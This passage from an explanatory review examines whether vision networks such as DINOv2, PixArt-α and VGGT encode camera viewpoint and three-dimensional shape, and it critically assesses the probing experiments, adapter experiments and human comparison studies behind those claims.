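Fine-tuning the language network while keeping the encoder frozen raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 3.0% to 68.6%, which confirms that the necessary information was reaching the language network. Even then, the model often failed to use its counts to identify the most common colours. It was right for only 35.0% of the objects, compared with 74.2% when the researchers gave it those counts as text instead of the images. This is good evidence that a model doesn't always use the information it receives, but without an intervention on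 the features, it doesn't show where in the language network the information is lost.

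## Whether features record where the camera stands

Depth and surface normals depend on where the camera is as well as on the scene. A network that represents three-dimensional structure might therefore also encode the camera's position, or at least its viewing direction. Two studies from 2026 tested for this information in frozen features, one using computer-generated pictures of two objects and the other using videos of real rooms.

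### Two spheres that never move in the picture

When a camera moves around two objects, their positions in the picture usually change, and a probe could predict the viewing direction from those positions alone. Ding (2026) removed this cue in *Beyond the Training Cameras*. Each of 48 computer-generated scenes contains a red sphere A and a blue sphere B of equal size on a chequered floor, with a lamp that casts shadows. For every camera position, the renderer adjusts the camera's zoom and orientation until the centres of the spheres fall on the same two pixels. The apparent size of each sphere, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor still change.

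The probes have to predict α, the horizontal direction in which the camera looks. It is 0 when the camera looks at right angles to the line from A to B. When the camera looks horizontally, B's depth exceeds A's by s sin α, where s is the distance between the spheres. At α = 30°, B is farther by half that distance. A network that encodes sin α therefore encodes which sphere is nearer, and by what fraction of the distance between them.

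In each scene, the camera follows ten paths and takes 14 pictures on each. Seen from above, six of the paths are circles that pass through the centres of both spheres, and four are ellipses around the midpoint between them. Ding trained the probes on the circles in 33 scenes, used seven more scenes to choose settings, and tested on the remaining eight.

The circles leave a gap on the far side of the two spheres, because most of each circle lies on the near side. If the spheres are 3 units apart, the smallest circle, with a radius of 2, extends 0.68 units past the line joining them. The largest extends 0.21 units past it, while one of the ellipses extends 3 units. Ding therefore sorted the 448 test pictures from the ellipses by how far the camera was from the nearest training camera, as a multiple of the distance between the spheres. In 200 pictures this value was below 0.25, so the camera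 was inside the probe's training range. In 203 it was at least 0.5, which Ding counted as outside. The other 45 were in between.

### One plane for all scenes

Ding tested four image generators (PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, or SD3) as well as DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. For each sphere, Ding averaged the features over a small square at its centre. The square always lies inside the sphere's outline, but self-attention can bring in information from the floor and shadows.

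One test works in the opposite direction to an ordinary probe and predicts the features from the angle. Let h be the difference between the two spheres' feature vectors, minus its average along the camera's path. Ding fitted

h ≈ p cos α + q sin α,

where p and q are two vectors that stay the same for all scenes. As the camera goes round the pair, the prediction moves round a closed curve in the plane that contains p and q. Using the cosine and sine instead of α itself gives 359° and 1° nearly the same prediction, as it should.

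An ordinary probe succeeds if any weighted sum of the features follows the angle α. This test requires two vectors to account for the changes in all the features at once. In PixArt-α, they accounted for 71% of the variation in the test scenes, but none of it when Ding shuffled the angles. That share rose abruptly from 42% after block (layer) 5 of the generator to 71% after block 6, then fell to 52% after block 7.

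Ding points out that a plane within one scene is unsurprising, because almost anything that varies smoothly as the camera circles the pair will partly follow cos α and sin α. The more interesting result is that the same p and q work in every scene, but a simple cue could still produce it. For example, the difference in apparent size between the spheres depends on sin α in much the same way in all the scenes.

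Some of the fit also depends on the noise added to the generators' input pictures. Ding used the same noise for all views of a scene. With fresh noise for every view, the plane explained only 34% of the variation. Ding also describes the plane as relational, because a plane fitted to one sphere's features alone explains 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the supplement, where a plane fitted to both spheres' features side by side explains 47%. The fit treats every number in the vector separately, so the 47% should be a weighted average of the results for the two spheres.

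### Inside and outside the probe's range

For the main comparison, Ding trained linear probes to predict cos α and sin α from a single picture. Two other decoders received only measurements of the picture. One was linear and used the position and area of each sphere's outline. The other was a small neural network that also used the area, position and spread of each shadow. The table gives the average error in degrees and the fraction of variation that the shared plane explains in each network. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average, and an error above 90° means the predictions tend to point the opposite way.

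| Network or decoder | Shared plane | Training paths | New paths, inside range | New paths, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| SD3 | 87% | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| MAE | 53% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
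| Measurements, neural network | – | 3.6 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Measurements, linear | – | 11.1 | 9.3 | 101.6 |

Inside the range, a few measurements predict the direction as well as any vision network's features do, so a good probe score there is no evidence that a network encodes more than the sizes of the spheres and their shadows. Outside the range, predictions from the features of seven of the eight networks stay within about 6 to 8 degrees of the true direction, while the decoder that uses the same few measurements is off by 63 degrees.

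The gap appears only outside the region the training cameras cover because many rules fit those cameras equally well. In a simplified version of the scene, the camera looks horizontally at the midpoint between two spheres 3 units apart. From 3 units away, at α = 30°, the spheres have depths of 2.25 and 3.75, so the nearer one looks 5/3 as wide as the other. From 6 units away, at α = 90°, the depths are 4.5 and 7.5, which gives the same ratio. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine the direction. But if the training cameras in some region are always close, a decoder can learn a rule that works up close and fails farther out.

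The measurements may still contain the necessary information even though the decoder failed. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a common type of small neural network quickly become linear outside the training range. Suppose such a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1, then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At x = 3 it would predict 5 instead of 9, even though x is all that is needed to compute the answer. Someone who knew the rules of perspective might well calculate α correctly from Ding's measurements.

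Ding's result rules out a narrower possibility, that the probes succeed only by a rule like the one the measurement decoder learned. Vision networks also have to infer direction from cues in the picture, and they apparently turn those cues into features from which a simple weighted sum gives the direction over a wider range of cameras. The raw input doesn't have this property, since probes on the features before the first layer were wrong by 73 to 98 degrees outside the range. An untrained copy of each network would have been a useful further control.

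This range also covers only the camera positions used to train the probe. DINOv2 itself has probably seen many pairs of objects from all sides during its own training. A strong plane does not guarantee good predictions for new camera positions, since SD3 has the strongest plane and the largest error of the eight networks.

### Cylinders, cubes and scanned objects

Ding then rendered the same views with other objects, lamps, colours and floors. In the next table, "inside" and "outside" again refer to new paths, and all errors are in degrees.

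| Objects | PixArt-α, inside | PixArt-α, outside | DINOv2, inside | DINOv2, outside | Measurements, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, varied lamp position | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| Spheres, varied colours | 9.8 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, varied floors | 9.7 | 39.8 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 3.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Cubes lined up with each other | 3.5 | 34.3 | 2.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
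| Cubes at a random angle | 4.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
| All of these varied together | 17.1 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 22.7 | 94.4 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

The two kinds of cube help to explain the failures. If the cubes always line up with the pair, the visible part of each face is a reliable sign of α during training. But how much of a face is visible also depends on the camera's height, and every picture outside the range combines a direction with a height that no training picture near that direction had. A probe that relies on the faces will therefore make errors there. When the cubes' angle to the pair varies from scene to scene, the faces are no longer a reliable sign, so the probe has to use something else and does better outside the range. The top of a cylinder can mislead a probe in a similar way, whereas a sphere's outline has the same shape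 from any height.

This means that a probe can fail because it learned an easy rule, even if the features also contain a better one. PixArt-α provides some support for this, since its plane for cylinders overlaps substantially with its plane for spheres (0.69, where 1 means identical), although the probe for cylinders fails badly outside its range. For the same reason, the experiment can't separate a new camera position from a new camera height.

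The scanned objects are the most important test of whether these results apply to ordinary photographs. Each scene contained two different household objects, each turned by a random amount, on a textured floor with realistic lighting. No network had much of a shared plane, and the best result was 14%, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. This makes sense if the features respond to the visible parts of each object, because turning a shoe reveals very different parts from turning a teapot.

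Within a single scene, PixArt-α's features did have a plane, which explained about a quarter of the variation. A probe trained on that scene alone was accurate to about 3 degrees inside the range but was wrong by 84 degrees outside it. Probes trained across scenes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE did much better outside the range, with errors of 14 and 22 degrees. DINOv2's error fell from 48 to 28 degrees when Ding averaged the features over a larger square. With only 33 training scenes, each with a new pair of objects, the probes had little chance to learn which changes are common to all objects. The results for scanned objects are therefore a weak basis for ranking the networks.

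### Editing the direction in PixArt-α

To test whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding edited the plane at block 6, in the patches at the two objects, and let the generator continue. Decoders that Ding had trained on unedited features then read the direction at later blocks. The table also shows how much each edit changed the generator's output, its estimate of the noise in the picture.

| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at block 27, the last | Change in output |
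|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove six other directions | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Turn the plane's reading by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Same shift in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

The six other directions are a good control because they contain slightly more of the features' variation than the plane does (34% against 31%). Removing them hardly affects the decoded direction, so the later decoders rely on the plane specifically.

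Ding concludes that the direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane. This is convincing for block 7 but less so for the last block. Each block in a transformer of this kind adds its result to the features it receives, so part of the plane at block 6 reaches block 7 unchanged. Some of the jump to 37 degrees may come from removing what the next decoder reads directly. By block 27, the error is only 13 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, so the generator must have recovered most of the direction from elsewhere, perhaps the patches of floor and shadow that Ding did not edit. When Ding turned the reading by 180 degrees, the later blocks also moved back towards the original direction.

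Ding next tried to turn the view in finished pictures. The procedure runs the generator backwards from a picture to the noise that would produce it, then generates the picture again with edits. Without edits, it faithfully reproduced 8 of 16 test pictures, and Ding used only those 8. Holding the plane at a new direction at every step in blocks 2 to 12 changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture. But the viewpoint moved by at most 7 degrees when Ding asked for a turn of 90 or 180 degrees.

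In another version, Ding adjusted the picture itself to make a probe at block 6 output a turn of 90 degrees. In one setting the probe's output came within 10 degrees of the target, but the spheres had only changed colour. The spheres cover 5% of the picture but received 42% of the adjustment. Changing their colour was an easier way to change the probe's output than redrawing the whole floor in a new perspective.

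These results differ from the depth edits in Stable Diffusion, which did move objects in the finished picture. Those edits changed features across the whole image, while Ding changed only the patches at the two spheres. The starting noise probably preserved much of the original layout too. PixArt-α could still have a representation of viewpoint that controls the scene and is spread over the floor and background, but the plane at the objects is not that representation.

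### Rigid motions and the group SE(3)

The angle α describes only one aspect of the camera's position. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for the full position in networks' features. (This is not the Chen who edited depth in Stable Diffusion.) The researchers took their question from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who argued that a being that could not move would never acquire the concept of space. Vision networks cannot move, and even those trained on video only receive the results of someone else's movement.

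A rigid motion moves an object without stretching it or turning it into its mirror image. Every rigid motion in space consists of a rotation and a shift, and six numbers describe it, three for each. One rigid motion followed by another is also a rigid motion, and each can be undone. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group, and this one is SE(3), the special Euclidean group in three dimensions. The order of the motions matters. A camera that moves 1 metre forward and then turns right ends up in a different place from one that turns right and then moves 1 metre forward.

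Chen and colleagues used videos of rooms in which only the camera moves, so every difference between frames comes from the camera's rigid motion. The camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, is known. They compared frames using four measures, each of which tests a different property of the features.

The first test checks whether frames with similar features also have similar camera poses. For each of 256 frames from a room, the researchers found the ten frames with the most similar features and the ten with the most similar camera poses, leaving out frames close in time. The score is the share of frames that the two lists have in common. Random lists would score about 0.04. Networks trained on three-dimensional geometry, such as DUSt3R, scored about 0.35 to 0.40 when the frames were far apart in the video. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.38 without such training, while several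 video networks scored only 0.15 to 0.25.

This similarity between the features and the camera poses is real, but it requires little geometry. Two cameras that are close together and point the same way take similar pictures, so any sensible measure of image similarity should find some of the same neighbours. Even DINOv2's architecture with random weights scored 0.11. The score also ignores distance and direction. On a badly stretched map of a city, most places would still have the same neighbours.

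The second measure estimates the number of independent ways the features vary around a typical frame. A camera can move in six independent ways, so for a static room this number should be at most six if the features change smoothly as the camera moves. Two standard estimation methods gave 9.2 and 6.4 for DINOv2, and 5.0 and 4.0 for raw pixels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this test is too easy to reveal differences between the networks.

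### Reading the motion from a difference

The third measure is much more demanding. Write z₁ and z₂ for the features of two frames and ΔP for the six numbers that describe the camera's motion between them, as seen from the first camera. If the features were laid out like space itself, one fixed matrix W would give

ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

everywhere in the room. A step forward would then always change the features in the same way, whatever the camera was looking at.

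Chen and colleagues fitted W on the first 80% of each video and tested it on the rest. It failed for all 18 sets of features they tried. DINOv2 had an R² of −0.28, which is worse than always guessing the average motion, and raw pixels had −5.29. The highest R² was 0.09, for V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained on video. They conclude that the features follow curved surfaces, on which subtraction does not correspond to motion.

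Curvature is a plausible reason, but an R² of −5.29 also suggests overfitting. W has hundreds of weights for each of the six numbers and is fitted to frames from a single room. Linear readouts of camera motion have worked better with more videos and with networks that process several frames together. *AC3D* (2024) fitted a linear model to a video generator's features for 900 videos and used it to predict the camera's path in 100 others, with an error of about 0.025 for rotation and 0.48 for position (in different units). *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on two video networks to recognise movements such as a pan to the left. Their average score was above 90, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But recognising a movement is easier than measuring it, and these networks could compare frames before the probe received their features.

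### A small adapter

The fourth measure lets a small neural network φ reshape each frame's features before the subtraction:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁)).

Chen and colleagues call φ a Poincaré adapter. It reduces the 768 numbers of a DINOv2 feature vector to 64 and then to 20, and W uses those 20 to compute the six numbers that describe the motion. With this adapter, DINOv2 reached an average R² of about 0.65 across three ScanNet rooms. CroCo, which learned from pairs of views, reached 0.38, and raw pixels scored far below zero.

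Because φ processes each frame separately, it in effect gives every frame a position on a map, and the predicted motion is the difference between two positions. No map of this kind can be exact. Suppose the camera moves 1 metre forward and turns right by 90 degrees, and does this four times. It goes round a square and ends where it started, so the differences between its map positions must add up to zero. But the motions, as seen from the camera, add up to 4 metres forward and 360 degrees to the right. The adapter can therefore only be approximately correct, and it works best when the camera doesn't turn much. Chen and colleagues derive the same limit from the algebra of SE(3).

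The camera's rotation was easier to recover than the distance it moved. Across 3,328 versions of the adapter for DINOv2, R² was positive in 88% of runs for rotation but in only 27% for distance. How far a point shifts across the picture depends on its depth when the camera moves sideways, but not when it turns. The distance moved is therefore as ambiguous as absolute depth, unless something in the room has a familiar size.

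### Typical rooms and unseen rooms

The 0.65 came from three atypical rooms and shows what is possible in favourable conditions. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 707 ScanNet scenes, DINOv2's R² reached 0.673 at best, but it was above 0.3 in only 3% of scenes and above zero in 31%. On 12-Scenes, a set of ten densely filmed scenes, DINOv2's R² was positive in 80%. Short videos explain many of the failures, since scenes with more than 1,000 pairs of frames succeeded 81% of the time.

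All of these adapters had trained on other frames from the same room. A stricter test used 31 new rooms, with adapters trained on between 5 and 200 others. The share of new rooms with a positive R² rose from about 18% with 5 training rooms to 50% with 200, and was still rising at that point. This is good evidence that some of the relation between features and motion is common to different rooms. But any R² above zero counted as a success, and in half of the new rooms even the adapter trained on 200 rooms did no better than predicting the average motion every time.

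The researchers also used the adapter in reverse. They took a frame's adapted features, added the change that W associates with a desired motion, and searched for the frame whose features were closest to the result. In about 60% of cases in unseen rooms, this beat the baseline of staying at the starting frame. Refitting the linear part to the new room raised the rate to 90–94%, but this requires measured camera poses from that room.

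Training on several views seems to make camera motion easier to recover. In *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation*, Nordström, Loiseau and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Poincar3 to match a teacher network's features for hidden patches. The teacher received extra views of the same scene. Using a Poincaré adapter, they found that Poincar3's features encode camera motion more accurately than those of other self-supervised networks. They also trained larger output layers on frozen features to predict the pose between views. On a score from 0 to 100 that counts errors of up to 30 degrees, Poincar3 reached 51.9 on videos of houses and DINOv3 reached 18.9. However, Poincar3 had trained on videos from the same collection, and it compares the views internally, while DINOv3 processes each picture separately.

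### How much the adapter supplies

Chen and colleagues conclude that an observer that never moves can discover space if a simple adapter first straightens out its features. But the adapter learned to do this from measured camera poses, which DINOv2 did not have. The experiment therefore shows that someone who knows the poses can find spatial coordinates in DINOv2's features, not that DINOv2 learned those coordinates itself.

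The paper's theorems support the same conclusion. One shows that if features change smoothly with the camera's pose, and every small motion changes them in a different way, then a linear readout exists for small motions around any given pose. Chen and colleagues call this result "essentially trivial". Another shows that if no two poses in a region give the same features, some nonlinear adapter can flatten the whole region, apart from the error that the square path illustrates. Raw pixels would often meet these conditions too, so the existence of an adapter is not remarkable. The evidence has to come from how small the adapter can be, how little data it needs and whether it works in new rooms.

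By that standard, the features do contribute something. The same adapter had an R² of −0.12 on an untrained copy of DINOv2 and 0.61 on the trained one, so training made the camera's motion much easier to compute. But the adapter has about 50,000 weights, and the three rooms together supplied only about 1,200 frames. Its R² was above 0.9 on the training frames, well above the result on new ones. R² also depended on the adapter's form, falling from 0.61 to 0.48 when the adapter received the difference between two feature vectors instead of each vector separately.

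The result also varies between networks that should be equivalent. Chen and colleagues trained DINOv2's architecture from scratch four times with identical settings, on a single 20-minute video of a walk through Amsterdam. The neighbour scores were almost the same each time, at about 0.38, but the adapter's R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. Training of this kind seems to place nearby views close together quite reliably, but how easily the exact motion can be read from the features seems to depend partly on chance.

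A distorted map would test more directly where the geometry comes from. An experimenter could change the recorded camera positions so that, for example, a metre near one wall counts as two, and train a new adapter to predict motions on this false map. If it did as well on new frames as the original adapter, the straight lines and equal distances would be coming from the training targets. If it did clearly worse, the features would fit the room's true geometry better than the false one.

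## Recognising one object from two viewpoints: people and networks

A network that represents an object's shape should recognise the object after the camera moves, whether or not a probe can read the camera's position from its features. Psychologists test this ability in people by showing them three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and asking them to pick the different object. In 2024, people did far better on this task than the vision networks they were compared with. In February 2026, researchers reported that VGGT, the multi-view network, scored about as high as people.

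### The 2024 benchmark

The task goes back to Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who in 1971 asked people whether two pictures showed the same object. Their response time increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Shepard and Metzler took this as evidence that people rotate objects in their minds, but later researchers proposed strategies that don't require a three-dimensional representation. The odd-one-out task doesn't settle that dispute, because it measures how well observers perform, not how they represent the object.

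In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 2,000 image triplets from four earlier collections, in 25 conditions. The first collection has colour photographs of familiar objects and of invented shapes called greebles. The second has grey animals, chairs, planes and faces in front of random backgrounds. The third has everyday objects without surface texture, and both objects in each triplet belong to the same class. The fourth has smooth, computer-generated abstract shapes, with five levels of similarity between the two objects.

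Some of the original experiments offered two choices and others three, so Bonnen and colleagues normalised the scores. If p is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, the normalised accuracy is

(p − c)/(1 − c),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With three choices, 86% correct gives 0.79.

People scored 78% on this scale. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. The largest CLIP scored 33%, and MAE did no better than guessing. Making DINOv2 thirteen times as large raised its score by only about 11 points, so size alone seemed unlikely to close the gap with people.

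People need time to do well at recognising one object from two viewpoints. When they see the images for less than a tenth of a second, they do about as well as the networks. With more time, they can move their eyes and compare details. People with damage to the brain structures that combine information across successive glances also perform much like the networks.

The networks could not go back and forth between images in this way because they processed each image separately. To get an answer, Bonnen and colleagues subtracted one image's feature vector from another's and trained a small classifier to decide from the difference whether the objects were the same. This worked better than cosine similarity and other distance measures. However, swapping the two images reverses the sign of the difference without changing the right answer, so the difference is an awkward input for a linear classifier.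 Bonnen and colleagues warn that other methods might suit some of the networks better.

### How VGGT learned from several views

Wang and colleagues trained VGGT on sets of 2 to 24 images, each set from a single scene. A DINOv2 encoder first processes each image separately and produces a feature vector for every patch. The vectors then pass through 24 pairs of self-attention layers. In one layer of each pair, a patch receives information only from its own image, and in the other it receives information from all the images. Each image also has an extra vector, the camera token, from which the network predicts the camera's position, orientation and field of view.

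Training reduces the errors in these camera predictions, the depth maps, the point maps and the tracks of points from image to image. The training targets come from depth sensors, computer-generated scenes and conventional reconstruction software. Training without the camera targets made the point maps clearly worse, while training without the depth targets made little difference.

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) compare these labels to the information people get from having two eyes and sensing their own movement. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since VGGT's camera positions are in a shared coordinate frame and its depth labels differ from the cues of stereo vision. They also correctly stress that neither the architecture nor the training objective contains built-in knowledge of objects, but the training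 images included collections that show single objects from many sides, which is good preparation for the odd-one-out task.

### Turning confidence into a choice

VGGT was not designed to judge whether two objects are the same, but along with each depth it outputs a confidence. If the depth error at a pixel is e and the confidence is c, the main part of the training error is

c|e| − α log c,

where α is a positive constant. High confidence makes a depth error more costly, but low confidence has a cost of its own. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives |e| − α/c = 0, so the best confidence is c = α/|e|. With α = 1, that is 10 for an error of 0.1 and 2 for an error of 0.5. VGGT has no access to its actual error when it runs, so it learns to output high confidence for the kinds of input on which its errors are usually small.

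Two views of the same surface contain more information about its depth than one view. VGGT's confidence should therefore be higher when both images show the same object. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa passed every pair of images in a triplet through VGGT and averaged the confidence over the pixels to score each pair. For each image, they then averaged the scores of the two pairs that contain it, and took the image with the lowest average as the odd one out.

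Suppose A and A′ are two views of one object and B is an image of another. The confidence is 12 for A with A′, 9 for A with B, and 8 for A′ with B. The averages are 10.5 for A, 10 for A′ and 8.5 for B, so VGGT chooses B, which has the lowest. This rule always chooses the image outside the most confident pair.

An advantage of this method is that it requires no training on the task. But confidence in depth can also fall for other reasons, such as thin parts or a very large change of viewpoint between A and A′. A pair showing two different objects is an unusual input for VGGT, because each set of images used in training came from one scene.

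### Did VGGT match people?

Across 21 conditions, normalised accuracy was 83.0% for VGGT, 78.9% for people and 28.5% for DINOv2-Large, which provides VGGT's encoder. The human scores came from more than 300 participants.

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but they may not be equally good. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from VGGT being about 1 point worse to about 9 points better. VGGT is therefore unlikely to be much worse than people under conditions like these, and may well be better.

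The 21 conditions appear to be the original 25 without the four that used random backgrounds. DINOv2 had come close to people on two of those, animals and planes, so leaving them out probably widened the gap between the two networks. Random backgrounds might also have been hard for VGGT, since two pictures of the same chair in front of different landscapes don't look like one scene.

Bonnen and colleagues conclude that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level perception of three-dimensional objects, but the three other multi-view networks they tested, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, did not reach the human level. Multi-view training can evidently produce a network that does, but it doesn't always. The four networks differ in training data and architecture, and their confidence outputs may not be equally useful for this task. No other group seems to have repeated the comparison yet.

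### Difficulty and reaction time

The same triplets also tended to be difficult for both VGGT and people. Bonnen and colleagues took VGGT's confidence for the pair it selected as matching and subtracted its average confidence for the other two pairs. They sorted the triplets by this margin into 30 bins. People were right 63.0% of the time in the bin with the smallest margins and 92.5% in the bin with the largest, and the correlation across bins was 0.83.

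A correlation between bin averages is usually much higher than one between individual triplets, because averaging removes most of the variation that the margin does not predict. The result shows a clear trend, but it does not show that VGGT can predict how hard people will find a particular triplet. A model's accuracy can also correlate with people's without multi-view training. In the 2024 study, this correlation was 0.35 for DINOv2 across individual triplets.

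Bonnen and colleagues used a different measure for reaction times. After each of VGGT's 24 layers, they compared the images' patch features by cosine similarity and chose the odd one out. The "solution layer" is the earliest layer from which this choice stays correct. People took about 3.2 seconds on the triplets that VGGT solved earliest and 4.2 seconds on those it solved latest, an increase of about 31 milliseconds per layer.

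The correlation was 0.80 across bins. After adjusting for the confidence margin, Bonnen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.16, apparently across individual triplets, which accounts for only 2.5% of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that the timing may match because the same triplets are hard for both people and VGGT, not because both use the same method. People move their eyes among the images during those seconds, whereas VGGT runs all 24 layers on every pair, however easy it is.

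### How VGGT matches points

What happens inside VGGT when two images show the same object? Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked for a rule that links two photographs of a rigid scene. A point in the first image could lie at any depth along its line of sight. From the second camera, this line of sight appears as a line in the image, so the matching point must be somewhere on it. If x₁ and x₂ are the two image positions, each with a 1 added as a third coordinate, the rule is

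x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0,

where F is a 3-by-3 matrix that depends only on the cameras. For two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way, the rule reduces to y₁ = y₂. The matching point is then at the same height in both images.

The researchers trained small probes to predict F from VGGT's camera tokens, and the error dropped sharply at around layers 12 to 14. The probes' success is unsurprising, since F follows from the camera positions and fields of view that VGGT learned to predict. It is more interesting that F becomes recoverable just after layers in which VGGT matches points.

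Each attention layer has 16 heads, which are separate sets of weights for mixing the patches. For every patch in one image, Bratulić and colleagues found the patch in the other image that received the most attention from a given head. For several heads between layers 10 and 16, this was usually the correct match. Earlier layers tended to match parts that look alike, such as one chair leg with a different leg, much as Stable Diffusion's features do.

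Two studies support this account. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) found that VGGT's attention between images concentrates on a small set of patch pairs that resembles a list of matches. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) found attention heads that do similar matching in a two-view network.

Bratulić and colleagues then switched off some of the matching heads. Disabling just four in one layer made VGGT's camera predictions far worse, while disabling heads in random early or late layers had little effect. This is good evidence that VGGT uses the matching heads, because disabling them changed the network's own output. A useful further control would be to disable the same number of non-matching heads in the same middle layers, since those layers may be important for other reasons. The researchers note that the matching heads may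 also have other functions.

VGGT uses more than visible evidence to match points. When the experimenters covered parts of an object in one image with white patches, about half of the attention heads that had matched those parts still attended to the right place, and the estimated camera geometry was only slightly worse. This makes VGGT robust, but it also means it can match a part that one of the images doesn't show.

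Bonnen and colleagues looked at VGGT's attention in a few odd-one-out triplets. At layer 15, a chosen point on object A attended to the same part of the object in the second view, while its attention to the other object was scattered. This fits the findings about the middle layers, but they picked the points by hand and did not disable any heads. Disabling the matching heads and running the triplets again would test whether VGGT's choices depend on them.

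### What the gap between VGGT and DINOv2 means

The scores of 83.0% and 28.5% are not enough to conclude that DINOv2's features contain little information about shape, because the two networks differed in at least three ways.

| | VGGT | DINOv2-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Labels for cameras, depth and matching points | Single images without labels |
| Processing | Two images together | Each image separately |
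| Basis of the choice | Confidence in predicted depth | Cosine similarity of features |
| Normalised accuracy | 83.0% | 28.5% |

*Approaching human 3D shape perception* (2023) provides some evidence on the first difference. Networks with conventional architectures came much closer to human performance when trained with multi-view objectives, but they generalised only partly to new object categories. Training therefore probably explains some of the gap, but the 2026 study doesn't show how much.

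The solution-layer analysis partly addresses the third difference, because it uses cosine similarity inside VGGT. In Bonnen and colleagues' example, the features of the two matching images become more similar in later layers, while those of different objects become less similar. But in those layers, each image's features also depend on the image it is paired with. Running VGGT on one image at a time and comparing the features would separate the effect of training from that of joint processing.

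Cosine similarity can fail even if the features describe shape perfectly. Suppose a network outputs four numbers for each image, two for shape and two for viewpoint:

- A: (1, 0, 3, 0)
- A′, the same object from another viewpoint: (1, 0, 0, 3)
- B, a different object from the first viewpoint: (0, 1, 3, 0)

The first two numbers show that B is the odd one out. But the method picks A′, because the cosine similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.1 between A and A′, and 0 between A′ and B. The viewpoint numbers are larger, so they affect the similarity more. A classifier that ignored the viewpoint numbers would always pick correctly.

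VGGT's design is further evidence that separate encoding is not the main obstacle, since its encoder processes each image separately and its later layers compare the images using the resulting patch features. Bonnen and colleagues describe this encoder as a frozen DINOv2-Large. If it was frozen, DINOv2's patch features contain enough information for a score of 83%, and the later layers only have to extract it. The argument is weaker if the encoder changed during training, which is possible because Wang and colleagues say they trained VGGT end to end.

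Still, comparing two pictures point by point can test whether they show the same rigid object. A similarity score between fully view-invariant features cannot do this for arbitrary objects because, by the proof described earlier, a measurement on one picture that is the same from every viewpoint cannot tell them apart. Eight matching points are generally enough to determine F. If the pictures show the same rigid object, every further match has to satisfy the same equation, but matches between two different objects usually do not. The test needs features that record where each point appears in its own image, and fully view-invariant features discard that information.

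## Whether invariance is enough for robust recognition

Deciding whether two pictures show the same unfamiliar object requires features that record where its points are. Everyday recognition is usually easier. A network that has learned to tell mugs from bowls only has to label the next mug correctly, whichever way it faces, so features that barely change with viewpoint might be enough. Tomaso Poggio and his colleagues developed a theory based on this idea, and a 2015 experiment seems to support it. But networks still misclassify familiar objects in unusual poses, which suggests their features aren't invariant enough, and they also give the same answer to images with different correct labels, which suggests they ignore differences that matter.

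### Learning from fewer examples

A child can learn to recognise a new object from a few examples, while image classifiers have usually needed large labelled collections. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013), from Poggio's group, conjectured that invariance is the key to learning from so few examples.

They proved a version of this for shifts of the image. The number of labelled examples that a linear classifier needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of independent values in its input. Suppose an object's picture is 20 pixels across and can appear anywhere in a window 80 pixels across. The window contains 6,400 pixel values, but a description that ignores position needs only about 400, so the classifier should need about a sixteenth as many examples. In general, if the window is r times as wide as the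 picture, invariance to shifts reduces the number of examples by a factor of about r².

Anselmi and colleagues covered other changes too in a small demonstration. They rendered pictures of cars and aeroplanes from three-dimensional models and gave each new picture the label of the training picture with the most similar raw pixels. When all the pictures had the same viewpoint, position, size and lighting, one training picture of each class was enough for good performance. However, the researchers used the three-dimensional models to standardise these pictures, whereas a network receives only the picture. The demonstration therefore shows how useful invariance would be, but not that a network can achieve it.

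The theory requires a description to be invariant and also unique, meaning that it differs between images that are not transformed copies of each other. A unit that always outputs the same number is invariant but not unique. Anselmi and colleagues showed how to meet both requirements by comparing an image with all the transformed versions of stored patterns, called templates.
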